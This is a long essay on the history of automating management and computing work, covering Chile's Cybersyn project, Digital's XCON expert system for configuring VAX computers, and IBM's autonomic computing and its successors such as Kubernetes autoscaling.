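Ratios let one program handle cloth, cement and absenteeism. They also made it easy to disguise a problem. If people at the plant had persuaded the engineers that its capability was only 60 tonnes, its productivity would have been a perfect 1.00. Its latency would have fallen to 0.60, but a filter that detects changes would not have flagged a figure that was wrong from the start.

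The plant sent its figures by telex, a network of typewriters that exchange messages over telephone lines and radio links. Staff in Santiago passed them to the national computer centre, where a set of programs called Cyberstride checked them for significant changes. Beer and his London contractors had already settled on the mathematics when one of the contractors telephoned him late at night about a new paper by two statisticians, Harrison and Stevens. Beer read it through the night, and the next day they replaced their approach with the paper's.

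The new method estimated the cause of an unusual figure. If an index that is normally about 0.80 falls to 0.60, the cause may be a passing error, a lasting drop or the start of a trend. The program kept a probability for each explanation and revised it as new figures arrived. As an example with invented numbers and only the first two explanations, suppose that after one low reading a passing error is four times as likely as a lasting drop. The next day's reading is 0.62. A reading that low has a 2 percent chance if the first was a passing error and a 50 percent chance if the drop is lasting. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by these chances gives (4 × 0.02) to (1 × 0.50), so a lasting drop is now about 86 percent likely.

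If Cyberstride found a significant change, the warning was to go only to the plant concerned. The plant and the engineers had agreed in advance how long the plant should need to put each indicator right. If it took longer, the computer would automatically notify the next level up, which had its own time limit. A problem that nobody fixed could eventually reach the minister, although Beer thought it would be a disgrace if one ever did. He called these rising warnings "algedonic" signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

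Beer planned to discard the daily figures once the program had analysed them, so that they would not feed a new bureaucracy, but the team kept them for the time being. Discarding them would have done a lot to prevent information overload, but it would also have made errors in the program harder to catch. Ackoff, for example, found the fault in his client's stock-control system by going through old daily reports.

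### Which parts worked

| Part | Purpose | State by 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between factories and Santiago | In daily use |
| Cyberstride | Filtering indicators and forecasting changes | Running, but late and slow |
| Checo | Simulating the economy over several years | Experimental |
| Operations room | Showing the results to people making decisions | Working prototype |

Chile built the telex network quickly because the state telecommunications company had 400 machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. Chile could not afford a computer for every factory, so the whole system relied on one mainframe.

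Cyberstride took longer. The program needed separate tuning for each indicator, and in May 1972 computer time was so short that the team was spending a week on eight of them. By July a temporary version was routinely processing thirty indicators, about as many as three plants would need. The first printout from the permanent version is dated 11 November. Beer wrote that by about then some 400 enterprises, covering roughly 70 percent of the nationalised economy, were operating the system through the telex network. At ten indicators each, they would have been sending at least 4,000 figures a day. His figure more plausibly counts enterprises with a telex link than those receiving useful forecasts.

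The figures did not arrive in real time either. Raúl Espejo, the project's senior manager in Chile, says in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that they came with a delay of a few days, which the team called "almost real time". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, drawing on Medina's book in his online notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022), concluded that the delay made Cyberstride a complete flop at catching problems early. Both descriptions can be right. A few days was a huge improvement for a ministry used to waiting months, but a plant manager learns of a breakdown the day it happens and has little use for a warning from Santiago later that week. Shalizi adds that this gave busy managers little reason to send their figures promptly.

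The economic simulator, Checo, had models of national income, inflation and foreign exchange by September 1972. Nobody was keen to rely on its results. Beer blamed the national statistics, which were out of date by differing amounts. He wanted to feed it the factories' figures and rerun a ten-year simulation every day, but the team never did.

The operations room, the part of Cybersyn most people have seen in photographs, was a hexagon ten metres across in a building that *Reader's Digest* had once leased. People sat in chairs and called up charts on the walls by thumping large buttons in the armrests. Beer avoided keyboards because he wanted workers' committees to use such rooms. Five buttons, each pressed or not, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, enough to choose from a list of thirty titles. *Operative communication* (Vehlken, 2022) traces the charts' style to a West German design school at Ulm,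 where the room's chief designer, Gui Bonsiepe, had developed computer symbols that did not depend on any one language.

None of the screens in the operations room was connected to the computer. Designers drew every chart by hand and photographed it for a slide projector, and staff changed the warning displays manually. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, and Beer spent that day supervising changes to a simulator display that would not animate properly. He wrote, "Of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'."

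Cybersyn took a lot of work to build and run. The project team had grown from 10 people to 35 by March 1972, and it still had to study every nationalised enterprise. Factories had to prepare daily figures, and telex operators had to send them. Beer expected the system to replace long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data, but there seems to be no record of how many reports it replaced or how many hours it saved.

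### The truckers' strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners began a national strike against the government. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long and depended heavily on their trucks for food, fuel and raw materials. Officials set up a command centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines and extended the network beyond industry. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. From these messages, officials learned which roads were open, where there were shortages and where to find the trucks still under government control, so they could send those trucks where people needed them most.

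Cyberstride played little or no part in this. Its permanent version did not produce a printout until November, and the temporary one had handled only a few dozen indicators in the summer. The operations room did not yet exist. Officials also did not need a computer to filter the messages, because reading 2,000 of them at a minute each takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people.

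In Ashby's terms, the telex network increased the government's range of responses, because officials could act on information such as which roads were blocked and which were open. Cyberstride was meant instead to filter information so that officials had less to read. After the strike, the government connected more ministries and the central bank to the telex network but did not extend Cyberstride in the same way. Beer concluded that when communication is instant, the filtering can be fairly crude.

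Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but thinks that telegrams would have worked as well and that telex's main advantage over the telephone was the written record it left. The strike ended in a political compromise in which Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet. Some popular accounts wrongly suggest that the network broke the strike.

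### Edwards's study of industrial output

For a long time, the evidence about the strike came mostly from participants' memories and government documents. Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, checked it against monthly production figures for twenty industrial sectors. The strike cut total industrial output by about 9 percent. Edwards also examined whether the four sectors the government had designated as priorities did better than they would have without that status.

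He could not compare their output directly with everyone else's, because some industries depend on trucks more than others. So he built an economic model to predict how much output each sector should have lost. The model combines two standard ways of describing production. In one, a firm can partly replace an input that runs short, and in the other it needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A bakery, for example, might switch to another fuel but cannot bake bread without flour.

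The four priority sectors beat their predictions by an average of 17 index points. To check whether chance could explain the gap between them and the other sectors, Edwards used a permutation test, which reassigns the priority label at random to four of the twenty sectors (there are 4,845 possible combinations) and measures the gap again. If priority status had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the real one would turn up about one time in ten (p = 0.100). Researchers usually require one in twenty or less. The result is suggestive at best, though with so few sectors a real effect could easily miss that standard.

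The protection was also concentrated in sectors with state-owned enterprises, simple supply chains and military help with distribution. In food and beverages, which needed coordination most, priority status gave no measurable protection. Edwards calls the results "a partial vindication" of Cybersyn.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the study compares sectors that had priority with sectors that did not, and priority could bring soldiers and scarce fuel as well as attention in the telex room. A state-owned firm with a simple supply chain and an army escort might have done well even if officials had used the telephone instead. The results are consistent with the network helping a government carry out its priorities, but they cannot show how much of the benefit came from the network, and they are not evidence that the forecasting software worked.

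### The argument over the cybernetics

Espejo argues that critics have judged the wrong thing, because the project's "huge contribution" was the Viable System Model, not its technology. After the coup he moved to Britain and developed a new version of Cyberstride for companies there and elsewhere in Europe. He found that clients were more interested in help modelling their organisations than in the software, which their own computer departments could write. This shows that managers found the model useful to think with, but not that it improved their results. Espejo also has a stake in the model, which he has spent his career developing and selling.

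The truck owners' strike also exposed a gap in how the team had applied the model. They had divided the economy by who owned the factories, and had treated distribution as a link between industry and its customers, with no management of its own. Beer decided that he had merged two levels of the economy into one, and in December 1972 he proposed a new level that would give distribution and local communities the same standing as industry. His colleagues adopted it as a way of thinking, but the organisation did not change. Beer maintained that the original model had been adequate for its original task. The omission was still serious, and Ashby's law could not have revealed it, because the law does not specify which disturbances to expect.

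Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been an early "dashboard", a display of performance figures with alerts. He thinks a dashboard is useful if it shows the right figures and somebody can act on them, but that it can't replace a market or a planning system. When a warning arrived, managers and officials still had to find the missing supplies. This is the best technical criticism of Cybersyn. Chile was short of foreign currency, and an early warning that a factory would run out of imported parts did not help pay for them. Flores reached a similar conclusion from inside the government. He still thought Cybersyn was useful after the strike, but saw that it could do nothing about inflation, hoarding, low copper prices or the threat of violence.

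The political argument is about who would have gained power. Allende had asked Beer to make the system decentralising, open to workers and anti-bureaucratic, and Beer insisted that it was. Chile's opposition called it a new form of government surveillance. The main safeguard against this was the time limits, which gave a plant a chance to fix its own problems before anybody above it found out. But Shalizi quotes Medina's book as reporting that when staff noticed a problem, they told the enterprise, the telex room at CORFO and Espejo's office "all at the same time", which removed the safeguard without any reprogramming.

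Workers also had less influence than Beer intended. He wanted them to help model their own factories because nobody knew a plant better than the people who worked in it. He later admitted that the engineers did not always work in that spirit, and that some Chilean professionals tended to talk down to workers. Shalizi concludes that ordinary workers were not involved, but Espejo remembers engineers agreeing on the indicators with managers and workers. Practice may have varied between factories, but Beer's admission is strong evidence because it goes against his own case.

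This is fair evidence that the system could have centralised power and that its rules would not have been enough to prevent it. But it doesn't show that the government controlled factories through Cyberstride, which hardly worked well enough for that.

*The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calls the project "a masterful branding effort" and denies that it was a road to socialism. Beer did care about publicity, and he urged the government to present Cybersyn as a symbol of Chilean achievement and proposed that Allende open the operations room in public. The room's futuristic chairs still attract people who hope that computers could run a socialist economy. "Branding" describes the room much better than it describes the telex network, which did dull but useful work in an emergency.

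### What the coup left unknown

Truck owners went on strike again in August 1973. The government used the telex network to find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles that kept running, and by mid-August 20 people had died. Early in September Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The military overthrew him on 11 September, before the move, and the project ended.

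By the time of the coup, the permanent version of Cyberstride had been running for ten months, in a country close to collapse. Nobody can know whether its warnings would have become useful with faster connections and several years of tuning, or whether managers would have started to report false figures once their jobs depended on them. The coup also prevented any test of Beer's most important political claim, that a ministry able to look into every factory would choose not to. Even without a coup, the experiment might not have run for long, because Shalizi doubts that Allende's government could have survived with its economic policies.

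In the 1980s a team in Uruguay used the forecasting method again, to track economic indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti's office. The team had better computers than Cybersyn's and worked in a stable democracy. Espejo was impressed by the software and by the president's support for it, but he found no sign that the project had changed how the government was organised, and he regarded the result as a management information system.

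## Expert systems: how XCON configured computers

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, wanted an expert system to solve a problem it had created itself. Most other makers sold standard systems with a few options, but Digital let customers choose the memory, disk drives, printers, cables and cabinets for each machine. By May 1979, a customer buying a VAX-11/780, one of Digital's larger models, could choose from 420 components. A typical system contained about 90, and nearly every order was different.

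At Digital's assembly plants, technical editors checked whether the parts on each order would make a working computer and worked out how to fit them together. They drew diagrams showing the technicians where each board went and which cable joined which devices. About one order in five lacked a part the machine needed. Six to nine months could pass between order and assembly, so a customer might not hear about a missing part until long after the sale. Polit, a Digital employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the technical editors' work had become a bottleneck.

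Digital tried to automate this work rather than reduce it by offering fewer options. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts failed, partly because conventional programs were hard to change as their programmers learned more about the task. Digital then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. He proposed an expert system, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

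### How R1 supplied a missing part

R1 had a database of components, a working memory that held the order and the configuration so far, and a set of if-then rules. It looked for rules whose conditions matched the working memory, chose one and carried out its action. This usually changed the working memory, so different rules matched next.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives English versions of several rules. One of them, ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-6, adds a regulator of type H7101 to the order if none is available. The rule applies only while the program is assigning power supplies and when a unibus adaptor, a module for connecting devices such as printers, is already at a known position in a cabinet. The cabinet must also have space for a matching power supply, and a power supply must be available.

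Suppose a customer orders an adaptor and a power supply but forgets the regulator:

| What the working memory contains | Rule R1 applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor in cabinet, power supply available, no regulator | ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-6 | Adds a regulator to the order |
| Adaptor in cabinet, power supply and regulator available | ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7 | Puts both in the cabinet |
| Nothing left that needs a power supply | A rule that ends the subtask | Moves on to the next subtask |

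At the second step, a more general rule for putting any available power supply beside any module also matched. R1 applied the rule that used more facts about the situation, so it installed the regulator as well. McDermott could therefore usually handle an exception by adding a more specific rule without changing the general one.

One real order in McDermott's report had 142 components. R1 applied about 1,250 rules to configure it and added five parts, including an H7101 regulator. It also left out two disk drives and noted that the customer might have forgotten to order a controller for them.

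R1 rarely had to undo a decision, because it did the subtasks in an order where each choice affected only parts it had not yet placed. The main exception was fitting boards into boxes with limited space and power, where it sometimes tried several arrangements. People who configured computers often had to go back and rearrange things.

McDermott had built the first version from two manuals and several days of instruction. By April 1979 it had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. The experts had assured him they had told him everything relevant, but when he showed them R1's work on harder orders, they asked how the program could have done that. They could say what was wrong with a particular configuration and how to fix it, but they could not list the exceptions in advance. As McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years*, R1 had about 750 rules by the end of September, because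 it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

### Fifty test orders

In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results in batches of ten, and McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the errors after each batch. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or 58 hours altogether. If all six worked on every order, the test took almost 350 hours of expert time.

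The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. The experts thought R1 would probably do a better job than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. Digital's staff expected it to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. Results over the next few months seemed to support these expectations. By April 1980, experts had examined R1's work on more than 300 further orders and found only nine unacceptable configurations.

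From May to December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital.

The 40 percent figure overstates how often R1 was wrong. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: incorrect component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, mistakes in the data people entered, and confusion by the person reporting. If each order in the 40 percent produced one report, R1's rules or database were at fault in three-fifths of them, or 24 percent of all orders.

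The experts had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24 per 100. This rough comparison suggests that R1 may have been no worse in the plants than in the test. Digital seems to have taken the correction of those 12 mistakes as a sign that few others remained. The low error rate in early 1980 is harder to explain. The experts may have applied a looser standard. McDermott's team had also rewritten R1 since then, and it was now handling more complicated orders at more plants.

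McDermott concluded that R1 had encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test. His figures for 20 sample orders show that R1 used about a third of its rules on every order and another third on none. A test that covers so few of the possible orders therefore exercises the common rules repeatedly but leaves many of the rare ones untested.

A test can remove only a small share of the errors that rare situations cause. Suppose that R1 lacked the rules for 100 such situations, each of which came up in one order in 500 (these numbers are invented). About 18 percent of orders would involve at least one of them. A test of 50 orders would reveal nine or ten of the gaps. Even if programmers fixed them all, about 90 gaps would remain, and R1 would still get about 17 percent of orders wrong.

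The test also left open whether R1's output suited the plants. R1 added any parts missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But in July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made it less useful, because plants did not add parts that a customer had not ordered. They assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. Six experts checking R1's configurations for correctness would not have found this problem. McDermott and two Digital employees changed R1 to configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without them, which took them less than a month of work.

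### Sixty changed rules a week

The number of rules fell only once:

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979, prototype | 250 |
| September 1979, delivery for testing | 750 |
| Mid-1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The rewrite took four person-months. Much of what McDermott's team removed was duplicated, or used many rules where one general rule would do. This excess had built up because McDermott had added knowledge one piece at a time, whenever an expert spotted a mistake.

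R1 then gained about 350 rules by the end of the year, mostly because people asked it to do more. About 100 of the new rules handled customers' special requirements, 100 planned where to put the cabinets in a room, and 50 let R1 configure incomplete orders twice. Only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week, counting each rule only once. Every three months, Digital changed about as many rules as R1 had contained when McDermott delivered it.

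XCON needed much more upkeep than a compiler because its rules described Digital's products, which kept changing, whereas a FORTRAN compiler relied on the fixed rules of algebra. A new Digital disk drive could need its own controller, cables, power and cabinet space. XCON could not configure an order that included a drive its rules did not cover.

Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after the program: a manager, three people collecting component data, five maintaining the rules, and three working out how other parts of the company could use XCON. The five maintaining the rules each took about three months to learn OPS5, the language the rules were written in. Polit says the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

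When Digital added XSEL, an expert system that helped salespeople choose components, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually created a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, which prepared people to support an expert system but not to do the research needed to design new kinds.

One of the main arguments for writing XCON as rules had been that they would be easy to maintain. Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues write in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital also found the product knowledge too complex for any one person to maintain, so it divided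 the rules into modules that different people could specialise in. Adding one rule was easy, as McDermott had said, but with thousands of rules it was much harder to know which others a new one might affect.

### What the savings figures are worth

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year, while *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* (1986) gives a higher figure in its title. Neither source explains what the savings included or how they were calculated. Both figures presumably came from Digital, since only Digital had the records.

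The estimates of XCON's savings may not all cover the same systems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) looks back on a set of configuration systems, of which XCON was the first. People repeating a total for the set could easily have attributed it to XCON alone. The estimates are fair evidence that Digital was pleased with its investment, but we can't rely on them for the amount it saved.

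Bobrow and colleagues describe how XCON could have saved Digital money. It configured orders faster and more accurately. Customers paid only after their machines started working, so a forgotten cable could delay a large payment. XCON also arranged similar machines in similar ways, which let Digital adjust its factory to a more standard product. The technical editors' time was probably a small part of the total savings.

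Even if the published savings figures are several times too high, XCON was probably a good investment. Developing it had taken over 50 person-years by 1986. At an assumed and fairly generous $150,000 per person-year, that is $7.5 million, less than a third of the lower published estimate of one year's savings.

It is less clear how much human work XCON removed. At 1,800 hours each, the original 12-person group worked 21,600 hours a year. Digital would have needed to process 7,200 orders a year to make up for that time if XCON saved an editor three hours per order, or 21,600 orders if it saved one hour. In 1980 there may have been no saving at all, because the editor at each plant had become R1's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams.

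By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 systems. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the technical editors were happier and getting more done, because they could concentrate on the interesting problems. Each mistake that XCON prevented also saved work for technicians, salespeople and customers. Given how much work one wrong part could cause, I would be surprised if XCON was creating more work than it saved by then, but there seems to be no count of hours to settle it.

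### Checking XCON and doing without it

People could check XCON's diagrams fairly easily. A technician would notice at once if two boards were assigned to one slot, and a computer without an essential cable would not run. XCON's rules were much harder to follow for the people who had to modify them, as with Rosenberg's airline reservation system.

McDermott worried that Digital's managers would expect XCON to become perfect, as they might expect of an ordinary program. He thought it would always make occasional mistakes, as human experts do. He wrote that finished programs have no bugs by definition, whereas when experts are finished, "they're dead." He wondered whether a large corporation would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

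In early 1980 Digital could have gone back to manual configuration within days, since the people who had done the work were now supervising R1. A few years later it would have been much harder. Polit wrote that XCON had become an integral part of manufacturing and configured every VAX-11 made in the United States. To replace it, Digital would have had to train many more technical editors to draw more detailed diagrams than editors had drawn before XCON. Experts could still have configured any one machine by hand, but probably not all of them at the usual pace. Even so, Digital's staff could still detect most of the errors that mattered.

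### The expert-system boom

XCON helped start a boom. Time reported that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could use to judge the technology. Around 1982 the popular press began to publicise AI widely, Japan made it the focus of a national computing project, and many American corporations decided they wanted expert systems too.

Few expert systems were nearly as big as XCON. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, says that any product of the time could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but only a few systems had thousands. XCON's size made it an unusual example to judge the others by, and so did its upkeep. A company that copied the idea might not have expected to need a dozen trained people to maintain the system.

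Some researchers expected trouble. At a conference in 1984, a panel that included John McDermott discussed a "deep unease" among experienced colleagues, who feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the discussion. (The first author is Drew McDermott, another AI researcher.)

Their fears were reasonable. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up on systems that companies had built early in the boom. Many AI vendors had failed or reorganised, and the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had expected. Companies abandoned or stopped using most of the systems Gill studied between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

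Gill found that managerial problems were the main reason systems disappeared. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company could not manage the change from development to maintenance, or its priorities shifted. Most of these systems had not failed at their tasks or cost more than they were worth. XCON's history fits this finding, because Digital spent years and a lot of money on the same managerial problems. A company that budgeted for building an expert system but not for maintaining it could easily end up with a useful program that nobody could update.

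Bobrow and colleagues say that Digital almost cancelled XCON three times, because the name "expert system" led people to expect an expert from the start and the prototype kept making mistakes. McDermott credited its survival partly to luck. A few managers believed in it at each stage, its progress was visible, and the project's spokesmen worked hard to stop people expecting too much.

### Why configuration suited an expert system

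Configuration was unusually well suited to a program made of rules. Digital's engineers had designed the components, so questions such as how much power a board needed and which slots it fitted had definite answers. Nobody can look up next year's share prices in the same way, and Bobrow and colleagues give "an expert who can make money on the stock market" as an example of something a company may want but can't get just by asking for an expert system.

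McDermott also had people who could recognise a wrong answer and explain how to correct it, which made up for their inability to list all the rules in advance. Digital's steady supply of orders kept revealing missing knowledge, and every plant benefited when the maintainers corrected a rule. The FORTRAN compiler had improved in the same way.

The size of the task also mattered. McDermott and Digital almost began with the PDP-11 instead of the VAX. The PDP-11 was an older line of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that if they had started there, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. Configuring the VAX was a task complicated enough to be worth automating but small enough for one researcher to make visible progress within months. XCON later configured PDP-11s too, once Digital had a trained group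 to extend it.

Besides these advantages, which made XCON workable, Digital had enough orders to justify maintaining it. The company could spread the cost of changing 60 rules a week over everything it sold. A firm that configured one complicated machine a month would have been better off employing a good engineer, because it would have had to update its rules almost as often if its products changed as fast.

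### Whether standard products removed the problem

Digital needed XCON because it offered customers so much choice, so simpler products might have made the program unnecessary. For small computers, simpler designs largely removed the configuration work without requiring better expert systems. Makers put more functions on the main board and adopted standard connectors, and most people now buy a laptop without considering whether its power supply needs a separate regulator.

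Makers of more specialised equipment continued to have this problem. In 1993, Wright and colleagues described PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. They saw a trend towards fewer options, but customers still liked to adapt products to their needs. The first product it handled, a system for routing digital signals, had perhaps 100,000 or more possible configurations. Before PROSE, manually produced specifications generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory.

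PROSE's developers had learned from maintaining XCON, so they kept nearly all the product knowledge in one place, as descriptions of each part and its limits, separate from the procedures that used them. For example, a shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so one description limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. The language they used could detect many contradictions automatically. PROSE could use the same knowledge to generate a list of parts or to check a customer's own list, so engineers could also use it to check configurations worked out by hand.

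Even with better descriptions, AT&T's products kept changing, some at a rate approaching the 40 to 50 percent a year that Digital had reported. Wright and colleagues thought the timing of the changes was a bigger problem than the amount, because the program's maintainers could not choose when a new product would appear, and customers could not order it through PROSE until the maintainers had added it.

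Other industries kept building configurators. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces them from rule-based systems, such as XCON and one for Westinghouse's elevators, to programs based on models of the product, and then to toolkits for mass customisation. A car buyer can now use a configurator on the maker's website to choose an engine, seats and wheels that go together. The maker no longer needs a salesperson to check each combination, but the buyer spends time doing part of the salesperson's job.

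## Computer systems that manage themselves: autonomic computing

XCON determined how to assemble a computer before it left the factory, but the customer's staff still had to install its software, tune it, repair it and connect it to their other machines. In 2001 IBM warned that the world would soon run out of people to do this work and proposed that computers do it instead. The company called this autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

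Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, argued in *Autonomic Computing*, a manifesto to the industry, that the main obstacle to progress was complexity, not slow chips or a lack of machine intelligence. Some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code. A single server could have hundreds of possible configurations and a firm could have thousands of servers, so administrators lacked what Ashby called requisite variety and could not keep adjusting them all in the minutes or seconds available. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) wrote that complexity "appears to be approaching the limits of human capability" and that self-management was the only option left.

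The manifesto also said that within about a decade, the internet might connect a billion people and millions of businesses. It cited "some estimates" that supporting them would take over 200 million IT workers, which was close to the population of the United States and meant one worker for every five people online. Horn did not say whose estimates these were.

IBM sold servers and management software, so it stood to gain from the remedy. But Horn acknowledged a difficulty, writing that to make computing simpler for administrators and users, "we need to create more complex systems".

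### The comparison with telephone operators

Horn's best evidence that automation could prevent a labour shortage was a chart of American telephone operators. One curve showed how many operators the telephone system needed with automatic switching, which AT&T introduced in the 1920s. A second curve showed how many it would have needed without automatic switching, on a scale up to 1.2 million.

Automatic switching relieved operators of an enormous amount of work, but the chart probably exaggerates how much. The second curve seems to be based on the assumption that Americans would have made just as many calls through operators. Without automation, calls would have cost more and people would have made fewer. Callers also took over part of the operator's job by dialling the number themselves.

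Connecting a call is also a much narrower task than running a data centre. A dialled number identifies one line, and the caller finds out within seconds whether the right person has answered. An instruction such as "Keep the company's website fast" can mean several things, and a change that speeds up the website today may cause a failure next month.

### One overloaded server in the control loop

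Kephart and Chess proposed attaching a program called an autonomic manager to each server, database or other component. The manager would repeat four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four would draw on shared knowledge, such as normal readings, past faults, the connections between components and the owner's policies.

Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), gave the example of a server that freezes for several seconds at a time and loses customers' orders. Its cache, a store of recently used data in fast memory, is too small. With invented numbers, the loop might deal with it like this:

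| Step | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads that orders normally taking 0.2 seconds now take 3, and that 4 gigabytes of memory are free |
| Analyse | Finds the same pattern in three past incidents, all due to a small cache |
| Plan | Rejects a restart, because the owner's policy forbids interruptions during the day, and chooses to enlarge the cache from 1 gigabyte to 2 |
| Execute | Changes the setting and sends the administrator a report |

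The manager then monitors the server again. If orders take 0.3 seconds, it adds the repair to the shared knowledge. If they still take 3 seconds, it can reverse the change and try another, or call a person.

The loop is a form of feedback, like Beer's factory warnings, except that the program also makes the repair. The loop's weak point is the analysis, which can mistake the cause of a problem. If a disk is failing and the program responds by enlarging the cache, the change might hide the symptom for a few weeks and leave the administrator with a reassuring report.

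Kephart and Chess listed four aims for such systems:

| Aim | What people were doing in 2003 | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuration | Spending months merging two systems or installing a major application | Fit in new components according to general policies |
| Self-optimisation | Setting hundreds of parameters by hand | Keep adjusting them to improve speed or cost |
| Self-healing | Spending up to several weeks tracing a serious fault | Find, diagnose and repair local faults |
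| Self-protection | Responding by hand to attacks and spreading failures | Defend itself and act on early warnings |

They expected owners to hand over control gradually. Programs would first only collect information, then suggest actions to administrators, and finally make lower-level decisions themselves as people came to trust them. Ganek and Corbi divided this progression into five levels, from "basic", where staff manage each component separately, to "autonomic", where business policies govern the whole system.

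At the third of these levels, "predictive", the system recommends an action and a person approves it. IBM listed "reduced dependency on deep skills" among the benefits of this level. That would help a firm that could not find enough experts, but people with shallower skills are worse at spotting bad recommendations.

Human error was part of the argument for going further and letting the system act. Ganek and Corbi cited an estimate that operators' mistakes caused about 40 percent of outages, and they blamed those mistakes on complexity and on having to decide within seconds. Automation could prevent many such mistakes. But its designers can make mistakes too, and Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones.

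### What happened to the 200 million workers

Dobson, Sterritt and colleagues reviewed the programme's first decade in *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010). They concluded that the labour crisis had not come, but that the original vision remained unfulfilled despite many impressive achievements.

How far off the forecast was depends on who counts as an IT worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 340,000 network and computer systems administrators in 2008, and about 3.3 million people in all computer and mathematical occupations in 2009. The larger total includes programmers, software engineers, database administrators and support staff. The smaller one is closer to the work IBM wanted to automate, but it leaves out many of the people who kept computers running. Neither includes office workers who spent some of their time dealing with computer problems.

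The forecast fails even against the larger total. About 220 million Americans were online in 2010, so at one worker for every five users the country would have needed 44 million. It had less than a tenth of that. Horn had also expected demand for skilled IT workers to more than double in six years, whereas American employment in computer and mathematical occupations grew by less than 15 percent between 2001 and 2007. (The collapse of the dot-com boom held it down.)

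Horn was describing a world without new approaches, and new approaches did arrive, so IBM has a partial defense. But this does not explain why the crisis had not appeared by 2010, when most firms still ran their own servers and, as Dobson and colleagues found, systems did not yet manage themselves. More ordinary improvements probably explain much of this, such as standard software, tools for administering many machines from one desk, and companies that hosted other firms' websites. The estimate of 200 million may also have been far too high from the start.

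### Self-management under other names

IBM's manifesto predicted much more accurately how firms would buy computing. It described a utility that would serve everyone from large corporations to home users, charge some customers by use, balance work across its machines and automate over 95 percent of systems administration. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. Customers of such a cloud service do not have to install servers or replace broken disks, because the provider's specialists do this for many customers at once. These specialists can fix a problem once for everyone, as the people who corrected the FORTRAN compiler did.

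Cloud providers also reduced the complexity they had to manage. Horn wanted autonomic systems to work across equipment from many manufacturers, whereas a cloud provider could fill its buildings with a few standard kinds of machine. Software called a hypervisor lets several customers' systems share one machine, so firms can replace many half-idle servers with fewer busy ones.

Automatic scaling is the closest thing to the loop in the table above. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, can calculate how many copies of a program it needs with this formula:

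new copies = current copies × current load / target load, rounded up

If four copies of a program are using 90 percent of their processors and the target is 60 percent, the program needs 4 × 90/60 = 6 copies. Kubernetes starts two more, and the same traffic then puts each copy at 60 percent. When traffic falls, Kubernetes removes copies. Operators don't have to watch the load, but they still have to choose the target and a maximum number of copies. Without a maximum, a fault that generates endless traffic would keep increasing the bill.

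Kubernetes is a cluster scheduler, which decides which machine each program runs on. An engineer specifies that five copies of a program should be running, and Kubernetes keeps checking how many are. If a machine running two of the copies fails, Kubernetes starts two more on other machines. Google had used an earlier scheduler, Borg, for about a decade before describing it publicly in 2015.

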